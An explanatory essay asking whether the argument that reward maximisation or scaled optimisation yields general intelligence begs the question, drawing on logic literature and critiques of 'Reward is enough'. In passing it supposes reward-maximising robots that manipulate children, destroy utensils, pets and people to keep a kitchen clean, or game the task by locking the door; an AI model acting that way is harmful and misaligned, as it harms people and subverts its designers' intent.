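# Does the argument that general intelligence will emerge from scaling optimisation beg the question?

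## The claim, the objection and what begging the question means

An artificial general intelligence is a machine that could achieve many kinds of goals in many settings, as people do. Optimisation is a process that changes a system so that it scores better on some measure, called the objective. The objective can be prediction accuracy or reward, which is a number that a learning system receives at each step and whose total training aims to increase. Some researchers argue that enough optimisation will produce general intelligence. Critics answer that this argument begs the question, because it takes for granted part of what it should explain.

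The claim is fairly simple. Take a system that training can change, and put it in an environment so varied that nothing does well there without perception, memory, planning and language. Then optimise it hard, which in practice means using more computing power, more data and a larger system (engineers call this scaling). The score can only keep rising if the system acquires the abilities that the environment demands, so a process that pushes the score far enough will produce them. Written out as an argument:

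1. Scoring very well on a suitable objective in a rich enough environment requires general intelligence.
2. Enough optimisation will produce a system that scores very well on that objective in that environment.
3. Therefore, enough optimisation will produce a generally intelligent system.

David Silver and colleagues have published the best-known version, with reward as the objective.

The objection is that optimisation needs an objective, so somebody has to decide which score to raise. Deciding what to aim at seems to be part of intelligence, perhaps the most interesting part. If so, the argument assumes the intelligence that the designer supplied and explains only the rest. Herbert Roitblat makes this point about computers, and the biologist Johannes Jaeger makes a related one about organisms, which he thinks have goals that no designer gave them. Proponents reply that one given goal can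 lead to many subordinate goals, and that training can install goals nobody wrote down.

People often confuse two complaints about the scaling argument. One is that a system that never chose a goal lacks something, and the other is that the argument is circular. Suppose someone claims that flour, water, yeast and a hot oven will produce bread. A baker had to choose the recipe, but that doesn't make the claim circular, and anyone can check it by baking. Now suppose the claim is that flour and heat explain all of baking, including the choice of recipe. That explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the baker. Whether the scaling argument resembles the first claim or the second depends on how much "general intelligence" covers.

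### Where the objective enters a training loop

For example, the system might be a program that drives a simulated robot vacuum cleaner around a simulated flat. The program uses many thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn sensor readings into movements. The parameters start out random, so the robot moves randomly at first.

A programmer writes the objective before the robot runs. Suppose the robot receives a reward of +1 for each unit of dust it picks up and −5 for each collision, and the objective is the total over ten minutes. If it picks up 40 units of dust and hits the furniture twice in one run, it scores 40 − 10 = 30.

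The last step is the update. A fixed rule compares the score with the recent average. If the run did better than average, the rule adjusts the parameters so that the movements in that run become slightly more probable in similar situations; after a poor run it makes them slightly less probable. Then the robot runs again, perhaps a million times. Mathematicians write θ for the parameters and J(θ) for the average total reward that a robot with those parameters collects, and the update is then

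θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where ∇J(θ) is the direction of change that raises the average fastest and α is the size of the step. In practice the rule has to estimate that direction from sample runs.

The objective is used only in the scoring step, and nothing in the loop changes it. If the programmer changes +1 to −1 and keeps the system, the flat and the update rule the same, the result will be a robot that avoids dust.

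Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, go through the same kind of loop. The system receives some text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of 0.2, the usual penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. An update that raises the probability to 0.25 cuts the penalty to about 1.4. Designers chose this objective too, although millions of other people wrote the text.

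So critics are right that a person writes the scoring rule, but nobody writes the parameters. The vacuum cleaner's programmer can read her line of scoring code and still not know how the robot has learned to behave. If she deletes that line after training, the robot will go on cleaning, because it uses only the parameters.

### Kinds of goals

The dispute turns on a few words that people use loosely, starting with the difference between achieving a goal and setting one.

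Goal-achieving is finding ways to reach a goal that somebody has supplied. A taxi driver does this when a passenger gives her an address. Goal-setting is coming to have a goal that nobody supplied, as when a retired accountant takes up the cello without anyone suggesting it. The taxi driver may decide to avoid the ring road, but however clever that decision is, it is a way of reaching the address, so it doesn't count as goal-setting in this sense.

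An agent chooses its actions for their likely results and changes them when circumstances change. A commuter who hails a taxi because the bus has not come is an agent. A stone rolling downhill reliably reaches the bottom, but it is not an agent because it would stop at a wall rather than go around it.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal, as when people save money for a deposit because they want a house. A terminal goal, which some writers call a final goal, is one pursued for its own sake, like listening to music for pleasure. The two can be hard for an observer to tell apart, and the same goal may be of different kinds for different people, since some save money for its own sake.

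Finally, a learned goal is the goal a trained system pursues, which may differ from the objective it was trained on. Suppose a dog's owner always picks up a rattling biscuit tin before she calls the dog, and gives it a biscuit each time it comes. After a month the dog comes at the rattle and ignores her voice. She meant to teach it to come when called, and she couldn't notice that it had learned to follow the rattle instead as long as she rattled the tin every time she called.

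Proponents of the scaling argument usually use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many settings. Some critics also require the ability to set one's own goals. In principle, a machine could have the first ability without the second, and the two sides would then disagree about whether it had general intelligence.

### Begging the question, from Aristotle to Jackson

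In everyday English, "begs the question" now often means "raises the question". The older sense comes from ancient Greek debating, where a questioner tried to refute a thesis by getting the answerer to grant premises one at a time. The questioner was not allowed to ask for the point in dispute itself. *A Question of Begging* (Basu, 1986) explains that the Greek phrase means asking for the proposition at the beginning, which was the one being debated.

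Aristotle's classic definition of begging the question, in *Prior Analytics*, is trying to prove a claim that is not self-evident by using the claim itself. Someone can do this directly or through other claims, as when they prove A from B and B from C, although C would naturally be proved from A. Aristotle's example is people who think they are constructing parallel lines but rely on facts that nobody could demonstrate unless parallel lines existed.

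In *Topics*, which deals with argument from common opinion, Aristotle lists five ways of begging the question. A debater can ask his opponent to grant the point itself, which is easy to miss if he words it differently. He can ask for a universal claim when he has to show only one case of it, or for particular cases when he has to show the universal claim. He can ask for the conclusion in pieces. For example, if he has to show that medicine is the science of health and disease, he may ask for health first and disease afterwards. Or he can ask for a statement that necessarily goes with the conclusion, as when he has to show that the diagonal of a square is incommensurable with the side (no unit of length measures both exactly) and asks for the claim that the side is incommensurable with the diagonal.

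In arguments about AI, a writer can beg the question piecemeal by assuming that training will produce planning, then language, then common sense, until the assumptions add up to general intelligence. On Basu's reading, Aristotle's rule about particular cases applies to a debater who assumes the cases, but not to one who has shown them. This answers the logicians Woods and Walton, who could not see why reasoning from examples to a general claim should be a fallacy, as the rule seems to imply. An experiment on a trained system is a case that someone has shown, so an argument based on such experiments can be too weak to support its conclusion without begging the question.

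Modern philosophers have found begging the question hard to define. Irving Copi's textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1961) represents the traditional view that an argument begs the question when one of its premises is identical to its conclusion. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, shows that an arguer can easily get around this definition. Instead of arguing "p, therefore p", the arguer can pick any unrelated statement q and argue "p or q; p or not-q; therefore p". No premise is identical to the conclusion, but the new argument supports p no better than the old one.

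Later accounts therefore look at why someone would believe the premises, but they disagree about whose reasons matter. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) compares the two main views. On the objective account, which John Biro developed, an argument begs the question if it has a premise that nobody could justifiably believe independently of the conclusion. On the subjective account, whether an argument begs the question depends on how a particular arguer came to believe the premise. In Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's version, as Ritola reports it, the argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in the premise depends on her belief in the conclusion or on her reason for believing it.

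One of Ritola's examples shows the difference. A man argues that Jones has never married, so Jones is a bachelor. If he learned from the municipal registers that Jones has never married, his argument is fine. But suppose he once decided that Jones looked like a bachelor, inferred from this that Jones had never married, and forgot how he had reached that belief. If he now uses the second belief to prove the first, his argument is circular, even though its sentences are the same as before.

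Ritola would keep both accounts. The subjective account is less useful for a public argument like the one about scaling, because nobody can trace how each proponent came to believe the premises, and a biased advocate doesn't make an argument worse. Readers need to know whether the argument should persuade someone who doubts it.

Frank Jackson's account of begging the question centres on the person who doubts the conclusion. *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects* (Davies 2008) sets out the account, drawing on Jackson's book *Conditionals* (1987). People offer arguments for two purposes. Sometimes they want to show a listener what his own beliefs already commit him to, and the premises need no support because he already holds them. At other times they want to convince someone of a conclusion he doubts. The speaker then implicitly offers evidence for the premises, which the listener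 may borrow. For Jackson, an argument of this second kind begs the question when anyone sane who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs on which the borrowed evidence would not count as evidence.

Davies states the idea of evidence in terms of probability. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H, relative to background beliefs B, if

Pr(H | E and B) > Pr(H | B)

that is, if H is more probable given E and B together than given B alone. The same E can pass this test for one person and fail it for another.

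An example from Sgaravatti, with some invented numbers, illustrates this. Jones kicks a ball between two white posts. A spectator concludes that Jones has scored a goal, and therefore that she is watching a football match rather than the rehearsal of a film about football. If someone already believes it is a match, seeing the ball cross the line might raise his probability of a goal from 0.1 to 0.95. If he is sure it is a rehearsal, the probability is zero both before and after the kick, since nobody scores goals in a rehearsal. He then has no reason to accept that Jones scored, so her argument can't persuade him that there is a match.

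High scores on difficult tasks may be strong evidence of general intelligence for a reader who thinks that intelligence consists in achieving goals. The critics' charge is that an argument relying only on those scores begs the question against a reader who thinks that intelligence also requires setting goals, since for that reader the scores may be weak evidence.

Sgaravatti's own definition keeps this dependence on the audience. An argument is circular relative to a body of evidence if someone with that evidence could justifiably believe each premise only by justifiably believing the conclusion. He illustrates it with the argument that God exists because the Bible says so and everything the Bible says is true. For most doubters this is circular, because they have no reason to trust the Bible on this unless they already believe in God. A doubter with good independent evidence that everything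 in the Bible is true could use the same argument without circularity. New evidence can therefore stop an argument from being circular. A premise about scaling that had no support in 2010 may have some now, so the charge of begging the question needs to be checked against current evidence.

### Why valid arguments are not all guilty

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity alone does not make an argument beg the question. If it meant that the conclusion was already assumed in the premises, every valid argument would beg the question, including the scaling argument as set out above and every proof in mathematics.

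Defining circularity in terms of reasons rather than truth does not by itself solve the problem. Sgaravatti considers the idea that an argument is circular if having a reason to believe its premises requires having a reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose that anyone with a reason to believe some premises also has a reason to believe everything that follows from them. Then every valid argument is still circular. In his example, someone with a reason to believe the Peano axioms (the basic rules of arithmetic) would have a reason to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, even if he is hopeless at mathematics.

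He answers this by considering the beliefs people actually hold. Mathematicians were fully justified in believing the axioms long before anyone had a justified belief in the theorem, so the proof gave them new knowledge. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, looks for a formal test along similar lines, in which a valid argument begs the question only if it could not add to the knowledge of a certain idealised reasoner.

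Even an argument with true premises can beg the question. LibreTexts' *Begging the Question* gives the example of someone who is unsure who was President of the United States in 1922. They hear an argument whose only premise is that Warren G. Harding was President that year, and whose conclusion repeats the premise word for word. The premise is true and the argument is valid, but apart from the speaker's word, the listener has no new reason to believe the conclusion.

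To show that the argument begs the question, a critic must show that someone who doubts its conclusion about general intelligence could have no good reason to accept a particular premise. Objecting that the conclusion follows too directly from the premises is not enough.

### Faults that look similar

People say "circular" about several other mistakes, and each calls for a different repair.

A circular definition explains a word by means of itself. If a dictionary defines an oak as the tree that grows from an acorn, and an acorn as the nut of an oak, a reader who knows neither word can't learn either from it. These definitions don't beg the question, because they aren't an argument. The problem arises when someone argues from such a definition. If "general intelligence" just means whatever heavy optimisation produces, then the claim that heavy optimisation will produce it is true by definition,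 and we learn nothing about machines from it.

Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) contains a famous example of circular explanation. Examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep, and he replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleep. He has renamed the effect and offered the new name as its cause. But he does not beg the question in Aristotle's sense, because nobody in the scene doubts that opium causes sleep and he is not trying to prove it.

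The candidate's answer does carry a little information, however. It puts the cause in the opium rather than in the dark room, the patient's tiredness or the doctor's soothing manner. It also implies that the next dose should work on a different patient, which could have turned out false. And it gives chemists something to look for, an ingredient with that power. Chemists did look, and found morphine, which acts on receptors in the nervous system. The problem with a dormitive-virtue explanation is that it stops early. "The system solves new problems because it is generally intelligent" is an explanation of this type. It rules out luck and memorised answers, but it doesn't explain how the system solves the problems.

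Equivocation is a change in the meaning of a word partway through an argument. For example, someone might argue that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, that anyone with a goal minds failing to reach it, and that the thermostat therefore minds when the room is cold. "Goal" means a setting in the first premise and a desire in the second. Each premise is fairly reasonable in its own sense of the word, and neither assumes the conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Words like "goal", "objective", "reward" and "intelligence" all have an engineering sense and an everyday sense, so arguments about AI are more prone to equivocation than most.

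The last and simplest fault is a premise without enough support. Suppose a friend says that the library will be shut today because it is a public holiday, and neither of you knows whether it is. His argument proves nothing yet, but you could check the premise on a calendar without knowing whether the library is shut. Aristotle distinguishes this fault from begging the question. He writes that if a premise is as uncertain as the conclusion, the arguer is clearly not demonstrating anything, but it is not yet clear that he is begging the question.

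Basu argues that anyone who uses an uncertain premise begs for that premise, and so also for everything that follows from it and the other things they accept, including the conclusion. That seems too broad, because it would make every argument with an uncertain premise circular. It would also obscure the difference between a premise that people can check and one that someone who doubts the conclusion could never have a reason to believe. Ritola more usefully treats begging the question as a special case of using an unwarranted premise. For example, the claim that more optimisation will keep raising scores may well be wrong. But people can measure scores without first agreeing on whether machines will become generally intelligent, so anyone who finds the claim weak should ask for data rather than call it circular.

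### Three questions to put to the argument

**Does a premise restate the conclusion?** The first premise of the scaling argument is true by definition if "scoring very well in a rich enough environment" only means "achieving many kinds of goals in many settings". The argument then depends entirely on the second premise. Aristotle pointed out that an argument can still beg the question when its premise and conclusion are worded differently.

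A term may change its meaning between the premises and the conclusion, and the most likely one to do so is "general intelligence". An argument may establish that optimisation produces general intelligence in the proponents' sense, then conclude that machines will have it in the sense that includes setting one's own goals. "Goal" can shift in the same way, from the scoring code a programmer wrote to something the trained system pursues.

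Jackson's test is whether someone who doubts the conclusion could accept the premise on independent grounds. Applying it requires specifying what the doubter believes. A fair choice is someone who grants that training loops work as described and produce useful tools, but thinks that no amount of optimisation will yield a system with goals of its own. Measurements of trained systems, facts about how animals came to have goals, or a mathematical proof could each give that person a reason to accept a premise before accepting the conclusion. The test also applies to the critics. Their objection relies on the premise that choosing goals is part of intelligence, and a proponent who defines intelligence as achieving goals may fairly ask for a reason to accept it.

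## Checking whether the reward argument is true by definition

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, make the reward version of the scaling argument in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve a single aim, maximising reward. They think one simple reward, rather than a separate one for each ability, would produce all of them if the agent's environment were complex enough.

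The reward argument's definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. An agent is whatever makes the decisions. At each moment it receives an observation and takes an action, which may depend on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment is everything else, including the agent's own body if it has one. It also produces the reward, which measures progress towards a goal. The agent may have to maximise the total reward, the average, or a sum in which later rewards count for less. Because the environment produces the reward, an agent in this sense always has a goal that came from outside it.

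Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger down. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the place, and it does better if it can mislead other squirrels about its stores. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade small children to make less mess. A third example is a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected. Collecting a few is easy, but collecting as many as possible might require the agent to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company.

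Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A reward signal can represent a goal, and an agent achieves the goal to the extent that it collects the reward.
2. In an environment as rich as the natural world, maximising even a simple reward requires many abilities, such as perception, memory, planning, language and social skill.
3. Therefore, an agent that maximises a simple reward in such an environment has those abilities.
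4. Circumstances there keep changing, so the agent must also be able to achieve a great variety of subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing.
5. General intelligence is the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts.
6. Therefore, an agent that maximises a simple reward in a rich enough environment has general intelligence.

Silver and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They separately conjecture that powerful learning agents will in practice become good enough at collecting reward for the hypothesis to apply to them. They don't guarantee how quickly this would happen, and they admit that someone could build an artificial environment in which learning fails.

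Having many subgoals is not quite the same as achieving a variety of goals. A robot that can fetch a mop, calm a toddler and unblock a sink to keep a house clean might do nothing when its owner asks for help with a birthday card. For some skills, the robot seems to have the ability and lack only the motive. But the argument only supports abilities that help with the reward, and these may be fewer than "a variety of goals" suggests.

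### Roitblat's charge of circularity

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis "entirely circular". He reduces it to three propositions:

- Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
- The measure of success is how much reward the agent collects.

The definition of intelligence and the measure of success together define intelligence as the ability to maximise reward. Substituting that definition into the opening proposition gives "maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward", which nobody would dispute. Roitblat compares this to explaining how people accumulate money by saying that they aim to be wealthy, when being wealthy just means having accumulated money. He also compares it to the explanation in Molière that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive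 virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep.

The substitution is fair wherever Silver and colleagues simply write "intelligence". But the sentence that Roitblat quotes for his opening proposition is about the abilities that scientists study under that name, including language and memory. Nobody defines language as a way of getting reward, so "maximising reward in a rich environment requires language" does not become a tautology when the definitions are substituted, and it might be false.

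Roitblat also objects that Silver and colleagues keep reporting facts that fit their hypothesis without considering other explanations. One of his examples, from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, is the theory that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. This theory sounds reasonable but doesn't fit the facts. Only certain privileged people ate the victims, and only parts of them, although those people already had enough food and other protein was easy to get. The squirrel story is similar, because it explains how memory could help satisfy hunger but doesn't establish that hunger is why squirrels remember.

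He next argues that reward selects among actions but cannot create them. A mouse in a dark cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however much reward that would bring. In evolution genes supply the actions, and in AI programmers do. This is clearly true of single actions, but less clearly of sequences. A robot vacuum cleaner with four possible movements has 4¹⁰⁰ possible routes of a hundred steps, or about 10⁶⁰, and its programmer did not write down the one it ends up taking. Reward can therefore lead to a route that nobody supplied, although it can't add a fifth movement.

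Both sides appeal to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered new opening sequences in Go and learned to balance influence against territory, without a separate reward for either. Roitblat replies that the designers had already solved much of the problem by giving AlphaZero the rules, a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, and a method for searching the tree of possible moves. It never had to learn that it was playing a game, or that it couldn't stack the stones in piles. He sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly.

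These are good reasons to doubt that AlphaZero tells us much about learning in the open world, but they don't make the argument circular. They show that AlphaZero had help besides reward. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, discussed the paper with the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson thought the paper should have explained how an agent builds a model of its world. Sutton answered that it is about the problem an intelligent agent faces, not methods of solving it. On that view, AlphaZero's search method doesn't count against the argument, because it belongs to the solution. The board and the list of legal moves are harder to set aside, because they fixed the form of the problem before any learning began.

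More fundamentally, Roitblat demands that a generally intelligent agent choose its own goals, representations and methods, which human designers now choose for it. Whether *Reward is enough* begs the question against him depends on its central claim, which has at least three possible meanings.

### Intelligence simply is reward maximisation

Sutton told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He started from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and added that the modern way to state a goal is as a reward.

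If the claim is true by definition, no experiment could count against it. It also begs the question against anyone who thinks intelligence includes choosing one's goals. They can accept every fact about squirrels and AlphaZero and still have no reason to accept the conclusion, because it follows from a definition they reject.

Sutton may not intend his definition as an argument. People can define words as they like, and a definition can help researchers decide what to work on. He compares reinforcement learning to the top level of the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for explaining brains, which covers what a system computes and why, while lower levels cover how. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal amounts to maximising a reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough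 for building AI. But whether every goal amounts to maximising a reward is a mathematical question that a definition of intelligence can't answer.

### Any behaviour maximises some reward

If a robot in a maze turns left at every junction, we can write a reward for it that gives 1 point for each left turn and 0 for anything else. After ten junctions the robot has 10 points, the highest possible score, so it maximises that reward even though it may well be going round in circles.

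We can define a reward that any fixed behaviour maximises by awarding a point whenever the system behaves that way. Every intelligent being therefore maximises some reward, but so do the left-turning robot and a lamp left switched on. Since all of them maximise some reward, that fact can't explain why squirrels, unlike lamps, are clever.

Roitblat recalls that the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain language by reward. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that the person had been rewarded before for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. But if the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch, Skinner could have made the same assumption about that response. Silver and colleagues answer the comparison with Skinner's behaviourism by noting that their agents can build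 and use internal states. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that even radical behaviourists never ruled out internal states.

The claim that any behaviour maximises some reward doesn't beg the question, because the left-turn trick proves it without any assumption about intelligence. But the claim is empty, and treating it as proof that reward explains intelligence would be equivocation. "Reward" would first mean a score written after watching the behaviour, and then a score that existed beforehand and shaped it.

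Silver and colleagues explicitly reject this reading. They grant that a reward can, in principle, be designed to encode any behaviour, but say they mean something much stronger. A critic who cites the left-turning robot against them is therefore attacking a claim they don't make.

### Which goals a reward can express

Sutton's older *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected total of a single number. It is easy to confuse with the claim in *Reward is enough*, but Doina Precup, who co-wrote that paper, lists the two separately in her lecture *On Tasks and Rewards*. The reward hypothesis is about whether someone can write a given goal as a reward, while the later claim is about the abilities an agent would gain by pursuing a reward.

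In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues test the older hypothesis mathematically. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward she writes. Alice may describe her task as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of particular courses of events. Her reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

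"Always turn left" is easy to express, as the robot in the maze showed. "Always move in the same direction, whichever it is" turns out to be impossible on a grid. A smaller example of theirs, with rooms and buttons added here, shows how this can happen. A robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. Alice wants it to press different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which way round. Write K for a reward in the kitchen and H for one in the hall, with a small letter for the colour. The acceptable behaviours earn Kᵣ + H_b and K_b + Hᵣ on each round trip, and the unacceptable ones earn Kᵣ + Hᵣ and K_b + H_b. But

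(Kᵣ + H_b) + (K_b + Hᵣ) = (Kᵣ + Hᵣ) + (K_b + H_b)

so the two acceptable behaviours together always earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones together. Alice can't make both of the behaviours she wants score higher than both of the others, whatever numbers she picks.

Sets of acceptable behaviours that reward cannot express are fairly common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, reward could not express some of the sets, and it failed more often when the acceptable behaviours were less alike. They also give an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists.

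Giving the robot a little memory sometimes solves the problem. If the robot's situation includes the last button it pressed, Alice can award a point for each change of colour. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group handled the example similarly, by enlarging the state.

Bowling and colleagues then ask what a goal has to be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

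- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity.** If it ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
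- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t.

If all five hold, there is a reward r such that the value u of a history that starts with event t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

In words, the value is the reward for the first event plus the value of the rest, possibly discounted.

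Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. Plan A earns £5 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns £8 but uses 12, so the firm prefers A. Suppose the firm instead tosses a coin before each trip, and on tails the car follows plan C, which earns nothing and uses 6 units. Following A on heads then averages £2.50 and 8 units per trip, while following B on heads averages £4 and 9 units. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the firm's goal. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example.

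Alice can express more with a reward made of several numbers. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that such rewards can always characterise a set of fixed behaviours. Peter Vamplew and colleagues have criticised *Reward is enough* for relying on a single number.

These results are counterexamples to "reward can express every task", so that claim is not true by definition, and without extra conditions it is false. This is a limited problem for Silver and colleagues, because they need only some simple rewards that lead to general intelligence, not a reward for every goal.

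The theorems also don't address how goals are set. Bowling and colleagues cover both an agent with its own preferences and a designer who wants an agent to serve hers. In both cases the preferences already exist, and the theorem only establishes whether a reward can match them.

### Many simple rewards would produce the same abilities

Silver and colleagues do make the stronger claim that many different rewards, in rich environments, would each lead to much the same abilities. A squirrel would have to see, move and handle things whether it maximised its survival time or its number of offspring. If so, the choice of reward would not matter much, and even a reward for collecting pebbles might be enough.

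This claim could turn out to be false. Suppose researchers trained agents in one detailed simulated world on a hundred different rewards. The results would count against the claim if most agents settled into narrow routines that scored well without planning or language, and in its favour if most developed similar broad skills. Someone who doubts the conclusion could run this experiment and accept the result without first accepting the conclusion, so on this reading the argument does not beg the question. The evidence in *Reward is enough* is thin, though. It is mainly programs that play board games and Atari video games or control robot arms, and Silver and colleagues concede that these settings are far narrower than the natural world.

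Glukhov argues that the reward argument's own example of a kitchen robot counts against it. A robot that maximised cleanliness might destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. It would then have no need to coax toddlers into being tidy. A defender could answer that overpowering a household takes plenty of intelligence. It seems harder to answer the case of a robot that locks the kitchen door and stays outside, which keeps the kitchen clean without language or social skills. Glukhov also points out that plants make up more of Earth's biomass than any other kind of organism, which suggests that reproducing well doesn't require a brain.

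A defender will probably reply that a kitchen with a lockable door isn't a rich enough environment. That may be right, but if a "rich" environment just means one where only a generally intelligent agent could score well, then high scorers in rich environments are generally intelligent by definition, and the reward for collecting pebbles plays no part in the conclusion. Calling every agent that fails "not powerful enough" also makes the claim true by definition. To keep the claim testable, defenders have to define richness in other terms, such as how many other agents live in the environment or how often conditions change, and they have to do so before they see how the agents turn out. Silver and colleagues give examples of richness but no measure of it, although the natural world is at least a definite example.

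Glukhov mainly concludes that a person outside the system has to supply the constraints. Someone must tell the robot beforehand not to kill anyone or smash the glasses, and decide how it should trade off conflicting objectives when time is short. A designer can build all this into the reward, but the reward then includes the designer's intelligence. This is a strong objection to the idea that a crude reward is enough for a safe and useful robot. It is weaker against the claim that a crude reward would produce a capable one, since a robot that destroys the household is unsafe but may still be capable.

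Glukhov also thinks that optimisation can't produce inventions, and uses error correction as an example. One way to protect a message from noise is to send it several times. Each repetition reduces errors but means sending more data, and optimisation can find the best number of repetitions. Another way is a block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair errors with less extra data. Glukhov says that no one can imagine optimisation arriving at block codes, and that inventions are human creations. Here he begs the question himself, because he gives people who think optimisation could produce an inventor no reason to change their minds. They could test his claim by looking at what trained systems come up with.

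### Why this explains achieving goals and not setting them

Suppose the claim about many rewards is true, and a machine learns geology, opens a quarry and runs a company in order to collect pebbles. It would be extremely good at achieving goals and would have subgoals its designer never listed. But everything it did would still serve the goal of collecting pebbles, which its designer chose. Silver and colleagues allow that an agent may learn from an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal, but they describe that reward as chosen to serve the designer's goal. So on its most defensible reading, their argument explains how an agent achieves goals but not how it sets them.

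Sutton's replies to Hanson suggest that he doesn't see a gap here. He says that AlphaZero starts with only the goal of winning and develops subtle notions such as the safety of the king, so a simple goal can lead to enormous complexity. He also thinks that people only appear to have many goals. In his view, someone who wants money, a big car and good relationships has one goal, reward, and is choosing between strategies for getting it.

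Hanson then told Sutton about experiments from the 1970s with animals that pressed a lever for food. When researchers put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage, the animals ignored it and kept pressing the lever. They ate from the bowl only when the lever was locked, and soon went back to check the lever. Sutton answered that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include intrinsic motivation, such as valuing an understanding of the world for its own sake.

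He may be right about that, but a reward that nobody can identify will fit almost any behaviour. If someone takes up the cello, we can say she found playing rewarding, and if she sells it a week later, we can say she found selling it rewarding. This is the same problem as with the robot that gets a point for whatever it does. To avoid it, Sutton would have to say what a person's reward is before seeing how the person behaves. He calls the single number his "null hypothesis" and says he will keep it for as long as he can, which seems a fair description of its status.

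### Coherence arguments and the twitching robot

A related argument starts from consistency and doesn't involve training. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a number, weights the numbers by their probabilities and picks the action with the highest sum. Inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry, which leaves it with a cherry again and three pence less.

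According to a classic theorem, agents whose preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous behave as if they maximised expected utility. The coherence argument is that advanced AI systems will avoid having preferences that others could exploit to drain their resources, so they will act as if they maximised expected utility and will therefore pursue goals.

The researcher Rohin Shah objects to the last step. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* retells his example of a creature that merely twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives such a robot a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its actual twitches bring about and 0 to everything else. The robot maximises that function perfectly, but it isn't trying to twitch or do anything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about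 the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might rate that history above all others.

This has the same problem as the reward for left turns. "A coherent agent maximises some utility function" is true, but we can't use it to work out whether the agent has goals. Someone could instead start with an agent that cares about outcomes, such as making money, and show that it should pursue them consistently. But this assumes that the agent has goals, so using it to convince someone who doubts that machines will have goals begs the question.

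AI Impacts accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goals, but argues that it pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. The *Comment* argues more narrowly that if it is a good idea to model a system as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it. This condition would exclude the twitching robot, because nobody could write down its utility function without already knowing every twitch.

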